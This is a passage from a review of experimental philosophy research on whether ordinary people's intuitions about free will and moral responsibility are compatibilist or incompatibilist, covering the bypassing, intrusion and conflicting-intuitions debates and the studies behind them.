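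Sixty people answered questions about either a deterministic universe or one in which human decisions are undetermined. The freedom-first chain fitted their answers well (p = 0.34), and the bypassing-first chain fitted them badly (p = 0.001). A small p here means such data would be unlikely if the chain were correct.

This is evidence against the bypassing-first chain, but it depends on assumptions that the method can't check. Each participant read about a randomly assigned world, so nothing in the participants' minds could have caused W. But their judgments about bypassing and freedom weren't randomly assigned, so a third factor might produce both. Rose and Nichols admit that they can't rule out models they didn't consider. The comparison also assumes that the questionnaire measures both judgments accurately, and this assumption turned out to matter a great deal.

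Rose and Nichols also needed to explain why denying free will would lead people to agree that decisions have no effect. They propose that many people think of a decision as something undetermined, so that nobody in a deterministic universe really makes any. In a second study, they asked different groups about decisions, mental arithmetic and earthquakes in such a universe. They found that 47% denied that people there make decisions, 12% denied that people add numbers, and nobody denied that trees fall over. Participants who denied that decisions occur were also much more likely to say that what people think and want has no effect on their actions. If this is right, the bypassing answers reflect a deeply held incompatibilism. Björnsson objects that this can't fully explain the bypassing answers, because in Murray and Nahmias's data the statements about wants and beliefs correlated with denials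 of responsibility even more strongly than the one about decisions did, and it is hard to believe that people think determinism would abolish wanting.

The rewording experiment bears on this dispute because it changed one of the judgments instead of only measuring both. If denials of freedom cause the bypassing answers, as in the freedom-first chain, then correcting those answers should not change the denials, because changing an effect does not change its cause. But fewer people denied freedom with the rewording, and Inarimori and colleagues conclude that this result is inconsistent with the freedom-first chain.

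"Inconsistent" is a little strong. The added sentences listed decisions among the causes of action, so participants also learned from them that decisions occur in this universe, which Rose and Nichols think many people doubt. That alone might have made the universe seem freer. Rose and Nichols also point out that half the participants still gave bypassing answers after the story had explicitly ruled out bypassing, which is odd if they had merely misread it. The experiment gives good reason to think that bypassing judgments lower some people's freedom scores, but it doesn't show that they account for most of the denials.

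### How much bypassing explains

Björnsson analysed answers from 155 people, some of whom had been asked about people in general and others about one murderer. Bypassing scores explained part of the gap between the two groups' responsibility scores, but 47% of it remained, with a wide margin of error (14% to 69%).

Björnsson also added the statement that earlier events cause people's actions *by* affecting what they believe and want, which is roughly the opposite of bypassing. Anyone who makes the bypassing error should reject it. Yet 122 of the 155 participants agreed with it, and those who agreed were slightly more likely to give bypassing answers. Björnsson thinks they understood determinism well enough and took "no effect" to mean "no independent effect". Someone might likewise say that the fifth domino in a row makes no difference once somebody has pushed the first, while knowing that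 the fifth knocks over the sixth. A participant who thinks of people this way could deny that they are responsible without having misunderstood anything.

Some philosophers argue this way. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, note that one main argument for doubting free will is that although the will has effects, this doesn't give us enough control. The bypassing hypothesis is about why lay people answer as they do, so it doesn't bear on that argument.

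In *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*, Cova replies to both sets of critics that noisy measurement would produce their results even if the bypassing hypothesis were true. Suppose bypassing does come first, and the true correlations are 0.8 between W and B and 0.9 between B and F. The correlation between W and F is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Suppose also that the questionnaire measures bypassing badly, so that scores correlate only 0.7 with what people really think. The observed correlations involving B shrink to 0.56 and 0.63, while the correlation between W and F stays at 0.72.

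| Chain | Predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing first | r(W,F) = 0.56 × 0.63 = 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Freedom first | r(W,B) = 0.72 × 0.63 = 0.45 | 0.56 |

The false chain fits the data more closely. Cova showed the same thing by simulating 200 participants whose bypassing judgments caused their freedom judgments. A little random error was enough to make bypassing look like only part of the explanation, as in Björnsson's data. With more error in the bypassing scores, the software that Rose and Nichols had used selected the reversed chain.

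The simulation shows that the critics' statistics could mislead, but whether they did depends on how noisy the real questions are. To find out, Cova ran a study of 499 people about John, a neuroscientist who gets Bill, his aunt's neighbour, to kill her. John either takes control of Bill's body, implants an irresistible urge in him, or offers him money. Participants tended to agree with Björnsson's statement about beliefs and wants even when John had taken over Bill's body, so the statement can't be measuring what Björnsson intended. They also tended to agree that what Bill wants has no effect when John had implanted the urge, although that urge was what made him act. Cova infers that people take "what Bill wants" to mean what he wants deep down.

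This is a good answer to Björnsson, but it creates a problem for compatibilists. If the statements are about what people want deep down, someone who agrees with them about a deterministic universe may mean that wants with causes outside us aren't truly our own. An incompatibilist who understands determinism perfectly might say the same. The bypassing hypothesis was attractive because it explained incompatibilist answers as a plain misunderstanding. On Cova's reading, some of those answers may express a view about which wants belong to a person, and compatibilists would have to argue against that view.

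### Ordinary cases of impossibility

All these studies ask people to judge fantastic universes. In *Compatibilism Can Be Natural*, Turri instead used short stories about everyday situations, in six experiments with about 900 people. In one story, a man has promised to deliver a package by four o'clock, but traffic makes it physically impossible. In another, the condition of a manager's brain makes it physically impossible for her to give an excellent employee a good evaluation. Participants rated statements from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint, and their ratings confirmed that they believed the stories. When Turri asked whether the person could still do what was required, the average rating was about 2.

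They held these people responsible anyway. Average agreement was 5.3 that the person had a moral responsibility to deliver the package or give the good evaluation, 4.8 that the person was responsible for the late delivery or the bad evaluation, and 4.1, which is neutral, that the person was to blame. When Turri added a clause saying either that the manager would endorse her evaluation on reflection or that she wouldn't, the average for blame rose to 4.8, and it made no difference which version participants read. Participants also tended to agree that she deserved blame and should suffer some consequences, though those who were most certain that she couldn't do otherwise were neutral about the consequences.

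Turri's participants don't treat the ability to do otherwise as a strict condition of responsibility. It still matters to them, since ratings were always higher in matching stories where the person could do the right thing. But being unable to do something at four o'clock is a much weaker constraint than having the past and the laws of nature determine one's whole life. The driver might have set off earlier, and participants may have blamed him for that. Turri answers that if people thought inability ruled out responsibility, they would be unlikely to judge inability at one time and responsibility at another without any prompting. The manager's story is a better answer, because it produced the same results but describes no earlier moment when she could have prevented the problem.

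The manager case is also a problem for the bypassing hypothesis. Brain chemistry determines her evaluation, as it determines the Ertans' decisions, yet people held her responsible and mostly excused the Ertans. Evidently, a neural description doesn't always lead people to excuse someone. It may matter more that the manager is one person who treats one employee unfairly.

### Cova's general case

Cova thinks natural compatibilism is the best approximation to the truth, although he doesn't consider the matter settled. The bypassing hypothesis, despite its problems, explains why people respond so differently to psychological and neural determinism, and he doesn't see how the freedom-first chain could. Emotion doesn't explain the compatibilist answers either. Cova and colleagues gave the Supercomputer story, among others, to patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions, and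 the patients answered much as healthy people did.

His largest study, with Thibaut Giraud, described determinism without mentioning laws or causes. They asked 4,430 volunteers to imagine living through the same stretch of time repeatedly. About 73% said the people around them would always behave the same way unless the volunteer intervened. The volunteers then imagined watching a man kill his neighbour in every repetition. Of those who had expected people to behave the same way, about 80% said the killer acted freely and more than 90% said he was morally responsible. The large sample makes up for the tiny groups of 2005, and nobody had to be told that the killer's behaviour would repeat. But films about time loops have made such repetition familiar, and a volunteer could expect the killer to do the same thing each time without believing that the past and the laws leave him no alternative.

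Cova defines free will as the control that moral responsibility requires, and where people's answers about free will and responsibility differ, he relies on those about responsibility. He observes that some languages have no phrase for "free will", while people everywhere hold one another responsible. Relying on responsibility helps his case. When he reanalysed a later study of the Supercomputer and Rollback stories, keeping only participants who thought the person had no chance of acting differently, 69% assigned blame or praise but only 48% agreed that the person acted of his or her own free will. In his own study, people firmly held Bill responsible when he killed for money he badly needed, but they were lukewarm about whether he had acted of his own free will. The evidence therefore favours compatibilism about the control that people require for blame, but is much more evenly divided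 about what they mean by "free will".

Cova's last argument is that compatibilist standards make practical sense and incompatibilist ones don't. Holding people responsible helps to regulate how they treat one another, and he can't see what anyone would gain by also requiring that their choices be undetermined. But people could come to have incompatibilist standards without gaining anything from them. We excuse someone who couldn't help what they did, and the excuse is useful because it usually applies to few people. Someone who learns that every action has causes outside the agent's control may extend the excuse to everybody and so become an incompatibilist, whether that applies the rule too widely or just consistently.

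## The argument that people believe choices escape determinism

Natural incompatibilists hold that ordinary people think earlier events determine when a pot of water boils but not what a person decides. They also hold that ordinary people think nobody could be responsible if earlier events determined decisions too. Researchers have to test these two beliefs separately.

There is good evidence that people believe choices are an exception to determinism. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, describe an earlier experiment in which Nichols told children and adults about events such as a pot of water boiling and a girl stealing a candy bar. He asked whether each event had to happen if everything in the world had been the same up to that point. Both children and adults were more likely to say that the water had to boil than that the girl had to steal. To find out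 whether people also think responsibility depends on this exception, researchers have to ask them to imagine a universe where choices are determined too.

### Universe A and Universe B

Nichols and Knobe described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything, including John's decision to have french fries at lunch. Given what came before, that decision "had to happen". Universe B is the same except that nothing completely causes human decisions. When Mary decides to have french fries there, she could have decided differently, even with the same past. Over 90% of the students thought Universe B was more like ours.

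The researchers then randomly assigned the students to different questions. They asked one group whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. When asked whether Bill was fully morally responsible, 72% said yes. The two majority answers are inconsistent, because Bill can't be fully responsible if nobody in Universe A can be.

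The long story might have made students forget which universe Bill lived in. To check this, Nichols and Knobe gave other students a single sentence in which Bill stabs his family to death, and 50% said he could be fully responsible. This was still far more than the 14% who had said so about people in general, though the comparison involved only 41 students. The gap also appeared in a story with no Universe A, about a genetic condition that made people do horrible things until somebody invented a pill for it. Students rated Bill, who killed his family before the pill existed, as more responsible than people with the condition in general.

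### Whether anger at Bill distorts the answers

Nichols and Knobe proposed that most people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, and that their emotional reaction to Bill's crime stops them from applying it. They call this a performance error. A tired accountant can add up a column wrongly and still know how to add. Similarly, a student who blames Bill may be failing to apply their own standard.

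Other research had shown that anger can spill over in this way. People who had just watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager judged unrelated cases of negligence more harshly. Making a wrongdoer even slightly more definite can also make people angrier. In one experimental game, players could penalise someone who had cheated the group and was identified only by a number in an envelope. Players chose harsher penalties and reported more anger if they had already drawn the number than if they were about to draw it.

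To separate emotion from concreteness, Nichols and Knobe wrote two stories about particular wrongdoers. Some students read that Bill, as he has often done before, stalks and rapes a stranger. Others read that Mark, as he has often done before, cheats on his taxes. Half the students in each case learned that the man lives in Universe A, and the other half that he lives in Universe B. Inarimori and colleagues give the percentages who said that he could be fully morally responsible:

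| | Universe A (determined) | Universe B (undetermined) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark cheats on his taxes | 23% | 89% |
| Bill rapes a stranger | 64% | 95% |

The choice of crime changed the results little in Universe B, but by 41 percentage points in Universe A. Nichols and Knobe infer that the tax case reveals people's real standard, on which determinism rules out responsibility, and that outrage at the rape keeps many people from applying it. Each figure in the table comes from only about 22 students. The researchers also left out the few students who thought our universe was like Universe A, because they suspected that such people have more compatibilist views.

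According to the luck argument, nobody could be responsible for an undetermined choice, but about nine in ten students thought Mark and Bill could be responsible in Universe B. The students may never have considered the problem of luck, but their answers suggest that the ordinary concept of free will is coherent, though it doesn't apply to us if determinism is true.

Nichols and Knobe thought the question was still open. Emotion might be part of how people normally assign responsibility, in which case the calm judgments would be the defective ones. But cheating on taxes is an everyday wrong, and they doubted that people judge it abnormally. If emotion does distort the answers about Bill, compatibilism could still be true, but those answers would not support it.

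Caruso (2012), in *The folk psychology of free will*, uses this research against compatibilists who say that our ordinary ideas of freedom and responsibility are completely consistent with determinism. Caruso concludes that ordinary intuitions are essentially incompatibilist and libertarian, and adds that our experience of acting supports the same conclusion. The students who thought our universe was like Universe B seem to accept a libertarian view of choice. But to call their intuitions essentially incompatibilist, Caruso needs a reason to set aside the 72% who blamed Bill, which the performance error was supposed to provide.

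There are several reasons to doubt that blaming Bill is a slip. People usually correct a slip, such as a wrong sum, once someone points it out. Nichols and Knobe told 19 people that the usual answers about Bill and about people in general were inconsistent, and asked which they agreed with more. Ten chose the general claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine chose the claim that Bill is. The group was tiny, but if blaming Bill were a slip, more of them should have taken it back.

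The philosopher Scott Kimbrough objects that strong emotion is not itself a sign of error. Affection for a friend may interfere with your judgment when you call the friend's poem moving, but if a stranger's poem makes you cry and you call it moving, your judgment is working as it should. Anger is a normal response to rape, and the students had no personal connection with Bill that might have biased them.

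Kimbrough takes another explanation for the figures from J. L. Austin, who observed that an excuse may be good enough for a small wrong but not for a grave one. For example, you can plead inadvertence for treading on a snail, but not for treading on a baby. Students may likewise accept "it had to happen" as an excuse from a tax cheat but not from a rapist. This explanation fits all four figures, since nobody in Universe B can offer that excuse. However, it is not quite a defence of natural compatibilism, because it implies that people treat determinism as an excuse for lesser wrongs.

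Direct tests also count against the emotional explanation. If outrage produces the compatibilist answers, the dementia patients with blunted emotions should have given fewer of them, but *Judgments about moral responsibility and determinism* (Cova, Bertoux and Bourgeois-Gironde) reports that they didn't. *Moral responsibility and free will* (Feltz and Cova, 2014) combined 30 studies that varied how upsetting the story was. Nineteen were unpublished, which guards against researchers' tendency to publish only striking results. Emotion had a fairly small effect overall, whereas the difference between abstract and concrete questions held up well. Natural incompatibilists therefore need some other reason to discount the answers about Bill.

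### The abstract question in four countries

The answers to the abstract question have held up better than the explanation for the answers to the concrete one. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues used the same description of the two universes and put the abstract question to the students in four countries whose answers Coyne later cited.

| Students in | Number | Our universe is like Universe B | Nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible |
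|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 82% | 75% |
| India | 55 | 85% | 72% |
| Hong Kong | 40 | 65% | 63% |
| Colombia | 70 | 77% | 68% |

The differences between countries could easily be due to chance, but with so few students the researchers could also have missed real differences. With 40 answers from Hong Kong, for example, the true share of incompatibilists among such students could plausibly lie between 48% and 78%. All the participants were also at university, where they would have met Western ideas.

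Sarkissian and colleagues answer two objections to the question. The first is that students might have meant to deny only *full* responsibility. But most people still gave incompatibilist answers when other researchers asked whether people in a determined universe could have free will, or whether they should still be blamed. The second is that the phrase "had to happen" might have made students think of fatalism, but most people also gave incompatibilist answers when a researcher removed the fatalistic wording.

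About fifty of the students thought our universe was like Universe A, and 61% of those students said people in Universe A can be fully responsible. Sarkissian and colleagues take this to mean that people who came to accept determinism would still believe in responsibility. The survey can't establish that, because it didn't follow anyone through a change of mind. But a student who is sure that people around us are responsible, and who also thinks our universe is determined, has to conclude that the two are compatible. If these students reasoned this way, they were more attached to responsibility than to any theory of what it requires.

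The agreement across countries is also limited to the abstract question. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues found in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019) that participants in 20 countries tended to assign responsibility when asked about a particular wrongdoer.

### Reading chance into the story

If most compatibilist answers result from intrusion, that would be another reason to discount them. This intrusion hypothesis is the counterpart of the bypassing hypothesis.

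Readers always add details that a story leaves out. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, call this importing if the added detail is consistent with the story, and intruding if it isn't. In an experiment they cite, people who listened to a story about God responding to two prayers remembered God finishing with one before turning to the other. The story didn't say this, and the same people said elsewhere that God can do two things at once. They had evidently pictured God acting as a human would.

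Rose and colleagues suspected that people also picture characters in deterministic stories as having open choices. They used a story by Nahmias and colleagues in which neuroscientists predict from a woman's brain activity, with perfect accuracy, how she will vote. Of the participants who read it, 94% said that she chose freely. The researchers also asked three questions about whether she could still have voted differently or changed her mind after the brain activity occurred or after she became aware of her decision. Of those who said she chose freely, 60% answered yes to all three, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had answered at random.

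In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues extended the idea to Supercomputer and Rollback, the stories on which much of the case for natural compatibilism rests. They analysed answers from 1,296 Americans who had correctly answered a question about what their story stipulated. Some read about Jeremy robbing a bank or saving a child, some about a robot doing the same things, and others about a person or robot whose action was not specified. The researchers asked for the chance, from 0 to 100, that Jeremy would do something different from what the computer predicted, with a matching question for Rollback. They counted any answer above 0 as intrusion.

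| Type of story | Gave a chance above 0 | Affirmed free will, among those who answered 0 | Affirmed free will, among those who answered above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 50% | 27% | 52% |
| Abstract | 64% | 13% | 45% |

The table combines the stories about people with those about robots, which exaggerates the connection between chance and free will, because participants were less willing to call robots free and also gave them less chance of defying the prediction. But the connection also appeared for human characters, and was stronger for them than for robots. Among participants who read about a human and answered 0, only 39% affirmed free will, compared with 76% for the robbery in the original Supercomputer study.

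This is a serious problem for natural compatibilism about free will, but Cova's reanalysis of these data showed that it is less serious for compatibilism about blame.

Participants gave a robot less chance than Jeremy, apparently because they see people, unlike machines, as able to resist the causes acting on them. This makes it less plausible that participants who gave Jeremy a chance were thinking only of the conditional ability, as a compatibilist might reply. A robot has that ability too, since it would have acted differently if its program had been different, so participants thinking only of that ability should have given the robot as much chance as Jeremy. Other researchers, however, doubt that the chance question measures what it should.

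The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that participants first judged that Jeremy acted freely, and then supposed that he must have had some chance of doing otherwise. As in the dispute over bypassing, the method can't prove which judgment came first. But if this order is correct, participants inferred from Jeremy's freedom that he could have done otherwise, as we would expect if they think freedom requires that.

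As Inarimori and colleagues point out, intrusion can't explain why people excuse everyone in a determined universe but blame Bill. If it did, intrusion should be more common in concrete stories, where compatibilist answers are more common. It was less common, at 50% in concrete stories and 64% in abstract descriptions. The result surprised Nadelhoffer and colleagues, who guess that an abstract description leaves readers more to fill in.

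### Stories that leave only the conditional ability

In three studies with 768 Americans, Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves tried to prevent intrusion by writing a story that makes determinism harder to miss. Some participants read that a man named Jim lives in an open universe, "like a garden of forking paths", where he has the unconditional ability to do otherwise. Others read that his universe is closed, "like a train moving down the tracks", and that he has only the conditional ability to do otherwise. In some versions Jim takes his dog for a walk, and in others he murders a stranger. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

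| Story | Average for free will | Average for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open universe, dog walk | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Closed universe, dog walk | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Closed universe with a description of Jim's brain, dog walk | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Open universe, murder | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Closed universe with a description of Jim's brain, murder | 3.1 | 4.1 |

About 65% of participants denied that Jim had free will in a closed universe, whether he walked his dog or killed someone, so a story about a particular person doesn't always lead people to give compatibilist answers. Adding that Jim's decisions were nothing more than mechanical events in his brain made almost no difference. This is surprising, given how much the same kind of description lowered ratings of the Ertans. Perhaps it had little effect here because participants had already read about the train and its tracks.

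Judgments of responsibility were more divided. In the closed universe, 46% of participants agreed that the murderer was responsible and 39% disagreed. Participants held Jim more responsible than themselves, with an average rating of 4.6 when Jim was the killer and 3.6 when the story was about "you".

The open and closed universes differ in more than which ability Jim has. In the closed universe, everything in his life is "in the cards", and he is "not the only deciding factor" in what he does. In the open universe, he alone is the deciding factor. A reader might take "in the cards" to mean fatalism, or might deny Jim free will because something else seems to be making his decisions for him, which is called bypassing. The researchers reply that determinism really does imply what the closed-universe description says, and that they excluded fatalism by stating that Jim could have acted differently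 if something beforehand had been different. That is a fair answer about fatalism, but it doesn't exclude bypassing. When they tested for bypassing, the data were consistent with bypassing judgments either leading to the denials of freedom or resulting from them.

### Giving in to a craving and resisting one

Most researchers treat such misreadings as faults in their stories and try to write better ones. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that they are discarding the most interesting result, because bypassing answers show what people really believe about determinism. He compares the situation to a survey about abortion in which some participants say that the fetus's soul goes straight to hell. Even if researchers think this answer is badly mistaken, they shouldn't reword the survey until nobody gives it, because it accurately records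 what those participants believe.

Like Rose and Nichols, Knobe stresses that people don't give such extreme answers about computers. So people seem to understand that something can be caused and still have effects of its own, but they think human action works differently and would break down if earlier events determined it.

In 2016, Knobe and Adam Bear published research on which kinds of behaviour people think determinism would rule out. As Knobe describes the finding, people think that someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. They would presumably say that Ruth could give in to a craving for soup in such a universe, but not that she could overcome it and order the salad. General confusion about bypassing doesn't explain this well, because people accept that someone could give in to a craving and so do what they want. They rule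 out resisting a want, perhaps because they think of self-control as a way of resisting causes and not as one more cause.

Compatibilists can grant that people sincerely believe this and still deny that it is part of their concept of free will. In Knobe's own comparison, people who think that abortion sends souls to hell have an unusual belief about abortion, but they mean the same thing by the word as everyone else. Similarly, people who think that nobody in a determined universe could resist ice cream may want only the self-control that compatibilists also want, and be mistaken in thinking that determinism would take it away. We could test this by telling them that resisting has causes too, such as wanting to stay healthy. If they then agreed that a person in a determined universe could resist, they had objected only because they mistakenly thought determinism removes self-control. If they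 insisted that resistance with such causes is not the person's own doing, their incompatibilism would not depend on that mistake.

In the discussion below his post, Knobe says that people who hold the extreme view also have a compatibilist intuition, and that philosophers start out with the same conflict but spend decades trying to resolve it.

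## The argument that each person has conflicting intuitions

Compatibilists and incompatibilists have each tried to explain away survey answers that conflict with their view, and neither side has fully succeeded. Knobe now argues that most people have both compatibilist and incompatibilist intuitions. If so, an even split in survey answers doesn't necessarily mean that participants fall into two groups. Every participant might have felt pulled both ways and chosen one answer only because the survey required it.

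### How one person could have both intuitions

Knobe's main example comes from law. A town forbids people to make music at home after midnight if they live within 50 feet of someone else. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She has broken the rule as written but done nothing it was meant to prevent. Knobe feels inclined to say both that she violated the rule and that she didn't.

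Knobe draws on research that traces these reactions to two ways of thinking about a rule. One is to check the concrete features of the case, such as the time and the distance. The other is to ask what the rule is for. If everyone thinks in both ways, everyone should have both intuitions, unless one way of thinking shuts off the other. A theorist could assume that this happens, but Knobe thinks the only reason to do so would be to avoid the prediction.

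Choosing an answer is a separate step from having an intuition. In an experiment Knobe describes, participants judged cases like the singer's and could win money by giving the same answer as another participant. They followed the wording of the rule more often than participants without this incentive. The money probably didn't change their intuitions about the cases, but it gave them a reason to pick the answer they expected others to pick.

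Deery, Davis and Carey (2014), in *The Free-Will Intuitions Scale and the question of natural compatibilism*, use a hypothetical survey of 100 people to show how badly a forced choice can mislead. Fifty people clearly prefer answer A, while the other 50 find the choice so hard that they might as well toss a coin. Half of the undecided people pick A, so A gets 75 of the 100 answers. A researcher would report that most people have intuition A, although half the sample had no real preference for it.

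Knobe concludes that the percentage of participants who give each answer has little philosophical importance. If participants have the same two intuitions as philosophers, a majority on one side shows only which intuition people tend to favour after a few seconds' thought. On this view, it would not matter much whether most people say that Jeremy the bank robber is free.

The argument is less complete for free will than for law. Knobe describes opposing processes behind judgments about rules, about sacrificing one person to save several, and about personal identity, but he doesn't identify any for free will. He and Nichols once proposed that anger at Bill competes with an incompatibilist theory, but that explanation has not held up well. He therefore has to rely mainly on the pattern of people's answers about free will.

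### People who agree with both sides

The most direct evidence comes from Deery and colleagues, who let people agree with both sides. They wrote compatibilist and incompatibilist statements, mixed them together, and asked about 250 people to rate each from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "neither agree nor disagree".

Some statements were about being the source of what one does. One was that deciding on the basis of my own values is "enough by itself for me to be the ultimate source of my decisions". Its counterpart was that this isn't enough, because I must also have had the final say about what those values were. Other statements were about the conditional and unconditional abilities to do otherwise.

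| Statements | Average agreement | Correlation with the opposing statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on one's own values or reasons is enough | 5.12 | 0.46 |
| One must also have had the final say about them | 4.86 | 0.46 |
| One could have chosen differently, but only if something had been different | 5.06 | −0.16 |
| One could have chosen differently with everything the same | 4.27 | −0.16 |

Knobe plotted each person's answers about being the source and found that most people had agreed with both sets of statements. More surprisingly, the more people agreed that acting on one's values is enough, the more they tended to agree that it isn't.

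A tendency to agree with almost anything on a questionnaire can't fully explain these results. People with that tendency would also have agreed with both sets of statements about ability, but the correlation between those sets was slightly negative. Participants also tended to disagree with statements of fatalism. They seem to have noticed some difference between the two sets of statements about being the source. When Deery and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, the two sets formed separate groups, though with some overlap.

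The researchers also considered whether a compatibilist could consistently agree with both. Someone might think that it isn't enough to act on one's reasons, but that it is enough to do what one wants and identify with it. But people who agreed that wanting and identifying are enough also tended to agree that they aren't.

The philosopher Stephen Morris praised the method but doubted that these studies show that people have any compatibilist intuitions. He also disputed what Deery and colleagues concluded about earlier experiments. They had found that people who thought events millions of years ago make our decisions happen were less inclined to hold others responsible (a correlation of −0.42). They found no such link for people who thought that our thoughts and desires just beforehand make our decisions happen. They therefore suspected that earlier results on both sides depended on describing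 determinism in terms of distant causes. Morris did not think this undermined those results. Deery, Davis and Carey (2015) replied to him in *Defending the Free-Will Intuitions Scale*.

There is good reason to share Morris's first doubt, because the statement that acting on one's own values is enough does not mention determinism. A participant may have assumed that people's choices are open, as most people believe they are, just as a waiter who says that five pounds is enough for the soup assumes that the kitchen is open. Deery and colleagues think the words "enough by itself" exclude any further requirement. Logically they do, but people may not read a questionnaire that strictly.

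The incompatibilist statements can also be read in more than one way. A demand for the final say about one's own values sounds like Strawson's demand that people create themselves, and the average rating of 4.86 is some evidence that ordinary people accept it. But a person might have the final say about a value by examining it and deciding to keep it, whoever taught it to them, which requires no infinite series of choices. Most participants in the study by Vonasch and colleagues thought people could choose films freely without complete control over their tastes.

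### Two murderers in twenty countries

Knobe also cites the survey by Hannikainen and colleagues, which had 5,268 participants in 20 countries. Of these, 2,381 read about a deterministic universe in which Bill kills his family with a bomb. About 31% failed the comprehension question. Of the 1,645 who passed, 47% said that Bill acted freely. On scales from 1 to 7, they gave him an average of 3.3 for control, but 4.7 for blame and 5.0 for deserved punishment.

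The remaining participants read about Martin, in a story based on an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Scientists have secretly put a chip in Martin's brain, and if he decides not to kill his friend Adam, they will use it to change his mind. Martin decides on his own to kill Adam, so they never interfere. Among participants who understood the story, 82% said that Martin acted freely, even though he would have killed Adam either way. Many participants therefore seem to care less about whether a killer had an alternative than about whether earlier events brought about his decision, although the stories also differ in length and motive. In mainland China, Hong Kong and Indonesia, the researchers found no difference in judgments of freedom between the two stories.

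The even split over Bill can't show that anyone felt pulled both ways, since each participant gave only one yes-or-no answer about freedom. Knobe points out that the split was similar in every region of the world, as we would expect if people everywhere shared the same conflict. But stable proportions can have other explanations. About one person in ten is left-handed in many countries, for example, and this doesn't mean that everyone is slightly left-handed. The regional averages also hide differences between countries that were too large to be due to chance.

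Knobe's other evidence from this survey comes from the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Most people think of 100 minutes first, but the answer is five minutes. Participants with higher scores were less likely to say that Bill acted freely. Since the test measures how people respond to a tempting first answer, Knobe infers that high scorers also feel some pull towards calling Bill free, but resist it more often.

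That is plausible, but we would see the same correlation if reflective people never had the intuition at all. The correlation was also small (−0.16), so test scores accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers.

Knobe calls the evidence "somewhat indirect and inconclusive" and says none of the studies he reviews set out to test his hypothesis. He admits that people might instead have one intuition at a time. For example, someone might have a 65% chance of having the intuition that follows the wording in any particular legal case. That person could give mixed answers across several cases without feeling torn about any of them.

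The evidence that each person has conflicting intuitions is better on other topics. In a version of the Ship of Theseus puzzle, an owner gradually replaces every plank of a ship, and then the old planks are used to build a second one. Vilius Dranseika asked people which ship was the original, and one answer they could choose was that it makes sense to call each ship the original. Most chose that answer, and some explained that they could see both points of view. The closest equivalent for free will is the questionnaire by Deery and colleagues.

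### Clusters, contexts and features

Other philosophers accept that ordinary thought has both compatibilist and incompatibilist elements, but don't think this makes it contradictory. May thinks free will is a cluster concept. Liberty and ensurance each count towards calling an act free, but neither is required, just as sweetness counts towards calling something a fruit even though lemons are fruit and aren't sweet.

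May tested this with variations on Rollback, the story of the restarting universe in which Jill steals a necklace. In some versions events can turn out differently each time the universe restarts, which gives her liberty, and in others they can't. She either deliberates before stealing, which gives her ensurance, or steals because somebody has brainwashed her. The table shows how many of the 226 participants agreed that she stole the necklace freely.

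| | Jill deliberates | Jill is brainwashed |
|---|---|---|
| Events may turn out differently | 96% | 39% |
| Events always turn out the same | 49% | 30% |

Like the earlier answers about Universe B, the 96% suggests that most people see no obstacle to freedom in an undetermined choice.

May predicted that people would be confused when only one factor was present, and the percentages seem to fit that prediction. The individual ratings fit it less well. When Jill deliberated in a universe that always repeats, the average rating was 4.7 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Answers spread evenly over all seven points would have a standard deviation of 2, so participants' answers lay further towards the ends of the scale than an even spread, even though the midpoint was labelled "in between". Either people disagreed with one another, or they felt torn and then answered firmly, as Knobe's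 distinction allows.

May also uses the results to argue against the idea that "free" simply has two meanings. If someone sits on a riverbank and then goes to the grocer's, they did in one sense go to a bank, so people should agree that they did. By the same reasoning, if "freely" had two meanings, most people should have called Jill free when she had only liberty or only ensurance. But people who hear an ambiguous word usually settle on one meaning without checking the other. If about half of May's participants settled on each meaning of "freely", their answers would have split much as they did.

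In *The folk psychological roots of free will*, Shepherd adds consciousness as a third feature. In the study, 456 people read about Mr. Q, who struggles not to swear when he is angry. The stories varied whether his universe is deterministic, whether he is conscious of the mechanism that controls his impulses, and whether that mechanism works when his boss annoys him. Participants rated whether he acted of his own free will. Each feature had its own effect on the ratings. The average was 5.5 out of 7 when all three features were present, between 4.6 and 4.8 when any one was missing, and 2.9 when all three were missing.

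Shepherd thinks this supports incompatibilism more than compatibilism. Liberty had the largest effect, and when Mr. Q's universe was deterministic, most participants cited that as a reason for their answer, though they had just read in the story that it might be relevant. Shepherd also notes that libertarians want people to control their actions too, so the effect of ensurance is not evidence against libertarianism. But a strict libertarian would deny free will whenever liberty is missing, and participants still gave Mr. Q an average of 4.6 when that was all he lacked. The effect of ensurance is hard to interpret because Mr. Q swears only when his control fails, so participants may have been responding partly to whether he swore.

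Knobe and John Doris earlier defended a view they call variantism, on which people apply different standards of responsibility in different contexts. A boy can be tall for a six-year-old and short for a basketball player without contradiction. Similarly, people might use a strict standard when they consider whether anyone in Universe A could be responsible, and a looser one when they judge Bill. This is an attractive explanation of why people answer abstract and concrete questions differently.

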